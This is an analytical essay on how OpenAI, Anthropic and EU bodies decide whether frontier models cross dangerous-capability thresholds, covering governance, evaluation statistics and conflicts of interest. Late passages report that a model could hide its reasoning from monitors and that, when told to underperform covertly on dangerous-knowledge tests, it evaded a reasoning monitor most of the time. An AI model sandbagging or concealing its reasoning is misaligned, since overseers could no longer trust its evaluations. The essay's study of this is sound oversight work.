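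The panel also depends on developers for much of its evidence. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups and researchers complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. Finland and Estonia also want the EU to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Hungary has asked for a team of evaluators with security clearance who could anticipate incidents.

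The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the European Commission had hired METR and other outside specialists to help spot signs that models might evade human oversight. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations, in which outside testers work inside a developer. These evaluations could give the AI Office evidence about a model before its release, but the panel would benefit only if the AI Office shared the results with more than three panel members.

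## Judgements made before a model is released

The European Union's panel can alert a regulator to a dangerous model, but the developer judges the model first, usually in the last days or weeks before release. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a written procedure for deciding whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. At both companies, the people who make the final decision also have an interest in releasing the model.

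### Who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the judgement starts with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. The group looks at biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It considers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

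The group first receives a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score at which the model may have reached one of the two levels. The group can accept the results or ask for slower work, such as red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also gets a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the remaining risk. It then recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.

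The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles the group's decisions. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework has a fast track for dangers that develop quickly, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

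Anthropic used a similar process in 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report suspected violations. This officer and the chief executive decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic, the policy required them if the model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was far enough below one.

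### Four decisions in sixteen months

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | It had not determined whether the model needed stronger safeguards | Released the model with them |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, in biology and chemistry | It would treat the model as High, as a precaution | Released the model with stronger safeguards |
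| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, in cybersecurity | It could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, in cybersecurity | The model had reached the threshold | Prepared to release it, with limited access to its strongest cyber abilities |

Anthropic's stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers that check prompts and answers for help with such weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but it expected that later models might. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it started preparing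 before it had a model that did. Without that preparation, a precautionary decision to apply ASL-3 just before release would probably have meant a long delay.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of changing an earlier commitment. One reader of the post asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had, and whether the provisional wording meant that Anthropic had technically kept its promise. Users get the same protection in either case, but if other promises take effect only when a model has definitely crossed a threshold, a company can delay them by leaving the question open.

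Provisional ratings can also last a long time. Fourteen months after the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still described the High rating in biology as a precaution that laboratory trials might change. These trials are slow and expensive, and a company that already has the safeguards in place has little reason to rush them.

Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four biology tests for the High level. One of these results depended on how OpenAI counted questions that the model refused to answer. Astra answered 63% of a 60-question test correctly, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide what a model knows, and this raised the score to 90%. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold, so the adjustment was reasonable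 here. But a model that refused more often could pass because of its refusals alone.

OpenAI also had to choose which scores would suggest a Critical level in biology. It set the thresholds for three of the tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it called the choice difficult. Astra scored well below all three. OpenAI reports the thresholds but not how much the experts disagreed, so readers can't tell whether any of them would have chosen a score that Astra had reached.

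### What changed in 25 days

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra for a few days and consulted experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks
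- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI attributes the firmer conclusion to more evidence and further evaluations, but it doesn't date every test, so some of the work may have begun before 7 August.

Astra might have memorized the answers to the benchmarks. It got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited another it had memorized in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also exploited two previously unreported flaws.

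OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to break into real, widely used software in a laboratory. They supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked Astra to try the official version, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours. These results are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the model did what OpenAI was worried about.

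There is still room for disagreement about the threshold, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges.

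Astra may be capable of such attacks despite its seven failures. If it had a 41% chance of solving each of the seven, it would fail them all about one time in forty. OpenAI's tests gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. These differences in set-up may explain the different results. Calling Astra Critical was a defensible judgement, but another group of experts could have read the same definition more strictly.

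### The arithmetic of "cannot rule out"

A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger accepts many false alarms so that it misses very few real dangers. This makes sense when a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm.

Suppose strong safeguards cost $50 million in delays and computing power, and would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model. Releasing that model without them would cause $1 billion in harm, 20 times the cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm without safeguards is *p* × $1 billion. This is more than $50 million whenever *p* is above 5%. In general, the safeguards are worth having if:

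*p* > cost of the safeguards / harm they would prevent

The cut-off would be 1% if the harm were 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and 20% if it were five times the cost. If the safeguards prevented only half of the $1 billion in harm, the probability of harm would have to be above 10% to justify them.

OpenAI applies a similar rule to alarms from the systems that monitor its models during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that when an alarm suggests a serious security violation, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing one job for an hour causes little disruption, so the rule is workable even with many false alarms.

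Acting on the suspicion about Astra took much more computing power and time. OpenAI monitored all use of the model with tools, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work covered. Many training and evaluation jobs stopped until engineers could move them to safer systems. Partly because of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

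Taken literally, the rule would also require the strongest safeguards for every model, because nobody can completely rule out that a model is dangerous. In practice, the decision-makers must have some cut-off in mind below which they consider a danger ruled out. This cut-off may differ between members, as it may when the EU panel votes on alerts.

Expert judgement matters more as models improve. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It added that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Such assessments can still be useful, but outsiders need to know what probability the assessors had in mind and how much they disagreed.

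### What the missing probability hides

OpenAI's 7 August announcement gave no probability that Astra was Critical, so an official reading it could not tell whether the company thought this was likely or only slightly possible. The difference matters if the official has several responses to choose from, but not if there is only one, since both probabilities may be high enough to justify it.

Suppose again that a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm. The company can do nothing, spend $50 million on safeguards that prevent half the harm, or halt development at a cost of $300 million and prevent all of it. The table shows the expected total cost of each option, with the cheapest in bold.

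| Probability that the model is dangerous | Do nothing | Add safeguards | Halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | **$50 million** | $75 million | $300 million |
| 20% | $200 million | **$150 million** | $300 million |
| 60% | $600 million | $350 million | **$300 million** |

A company could describe its view as "cannot rule out" in all three rows, although each calls for a different response.

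OpenAI faced this choice with Astra. Under its 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, it paused only the work that didn't meet its new security rules. It could argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that the new rules were the safeguards the framework required. A critic could reply that a company which thought Astra was probably Critical should have stopped everything. Without an estimate of the probability that Astra was Critical, neither side can show that the response was too weak or too strong.

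People could also check the company's judgement within weeks if it gave a number. If OpenAI had said on 7 August that there was a 70% chance it would rate Astra as Critical by the end of September, that forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.09. The rating would still come from the company, so an outside body should confirm it.

Companies may worry that journalists or courts would misuse a risk estimate if it were published. They could first share it confidentially with their boards and regulators, then publish it once the follow-up tests are complete.

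### Outside evaluators on a release schedule

Outside bodies can check a developer's judgement, but their tests often involve few attempts. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed a simulated cyberattack from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. For an attacker who can make five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 29% at the low end of that range and 99% at the high end. This uncertainty may not matter for a threshold decision, for which one success can be enough, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how often real attacks would work.

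The improvement between April and May is uncertain too. The interval for 6 out of 10 runs from about 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the earlier one. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but ten more attempts with each would have given a much firmer answer.

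METR published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and did not call any of them robust. Publishing all three was more useful than giving a single precise number, because readers could see that the measurement had become unreliable. But a company whose threshold depended on the time horizon would have had to choose one of the three, and might have been tempted to choose the most convenient.

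Some outside testing of Astra was unfinished when the model came out. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. It found that Astra could do much more without writing its reasoning down, and could control what it did write much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. It had limited time and didn't finish testing Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice.

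This gap matters because developers use a model's written reasoning to check whether it is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did this without being told to. Deliberate underperformance could undermine the finding that Astra is below the Critical level in biology, but not the finding that it is Critical in cybersecurity, since a model can't fake a working attack by underperforming.

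Access also varies between evaluators. SecureBio, which tested Astra's knowledge of biology, received a version trained not to refuse dangerous questions. The AI Security Institute used an interface that did not always provide summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in its long cyberattack simulations. The institute warned that such gaps could weaken monitoring if they remained after release.

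### Conflicts of interest

A developer that finds its own model too dangerous to release loses sales and may fall behind its competitors. Under OpenAI's framework, the executive who makes the final decision also appoints the members of the committee that assesses the danger. The committee may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

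OpenAI replies that several other people can check the decision. The board's committee can review it and demand reports, the board can reverse it, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and the company publishes its reasoning for major releases. These are real safeguards, and the system card for Astra contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI. But the public usually sees the evidence only on the day of release. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. It added that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, a qualification that would have been more useful before the decision.

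Competition can also change the rules themselves. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that experts on AI safety and security were split over the changes to the framework.

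Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but any company can use it to justify continuing, and it depends on a forecast about rivals that the company has an interest in making.

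Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic relies more on Risk Reports, in which it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. It aims to have credible, independent outsiders review these reports. For AI that could automate research in important fields, it plans a review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party". A reviewer who can criticise the company's reasoning as well as run tests could ask what probability each conclusion is based on. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so the reviewer would also need to check whether the threshold had changed since the last report.

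### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, the arrangement the European AI Office has sought advice on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

Embedded evaluators could solve much of the problem of too little time for testing. They could test a model while it is still in training, repeat the tests as it improves, and have most of their results ready when the company starts to plan its release. They could also see failed tests and internal disagreements that never reach a system card. For Astra, an evaluator already working at OpenAI might have finished the agent tests that the AI Security Institute had no time for.

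Evaluators who work inside the company are not necessarily independent. They may soften their criticism if they depend on the developer for pay or continued access, or if they have daily contact with its staff. Financial auditors have long faced this problem because the companies they audit pay them. It would help if a regulator or a common fund paid the evaluators, and if they could publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

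Evaluators will also have more influence if they give a probability to the Safety Advisory Group and the board before the release decision, because afterwards they can only explain what went wrong. The companies could show that the arrangement works by publishing, with each major release, what the evaluators asked to see, what the company refused to show them, and whether the evaluators agreed with the company's verdict on the threshold.
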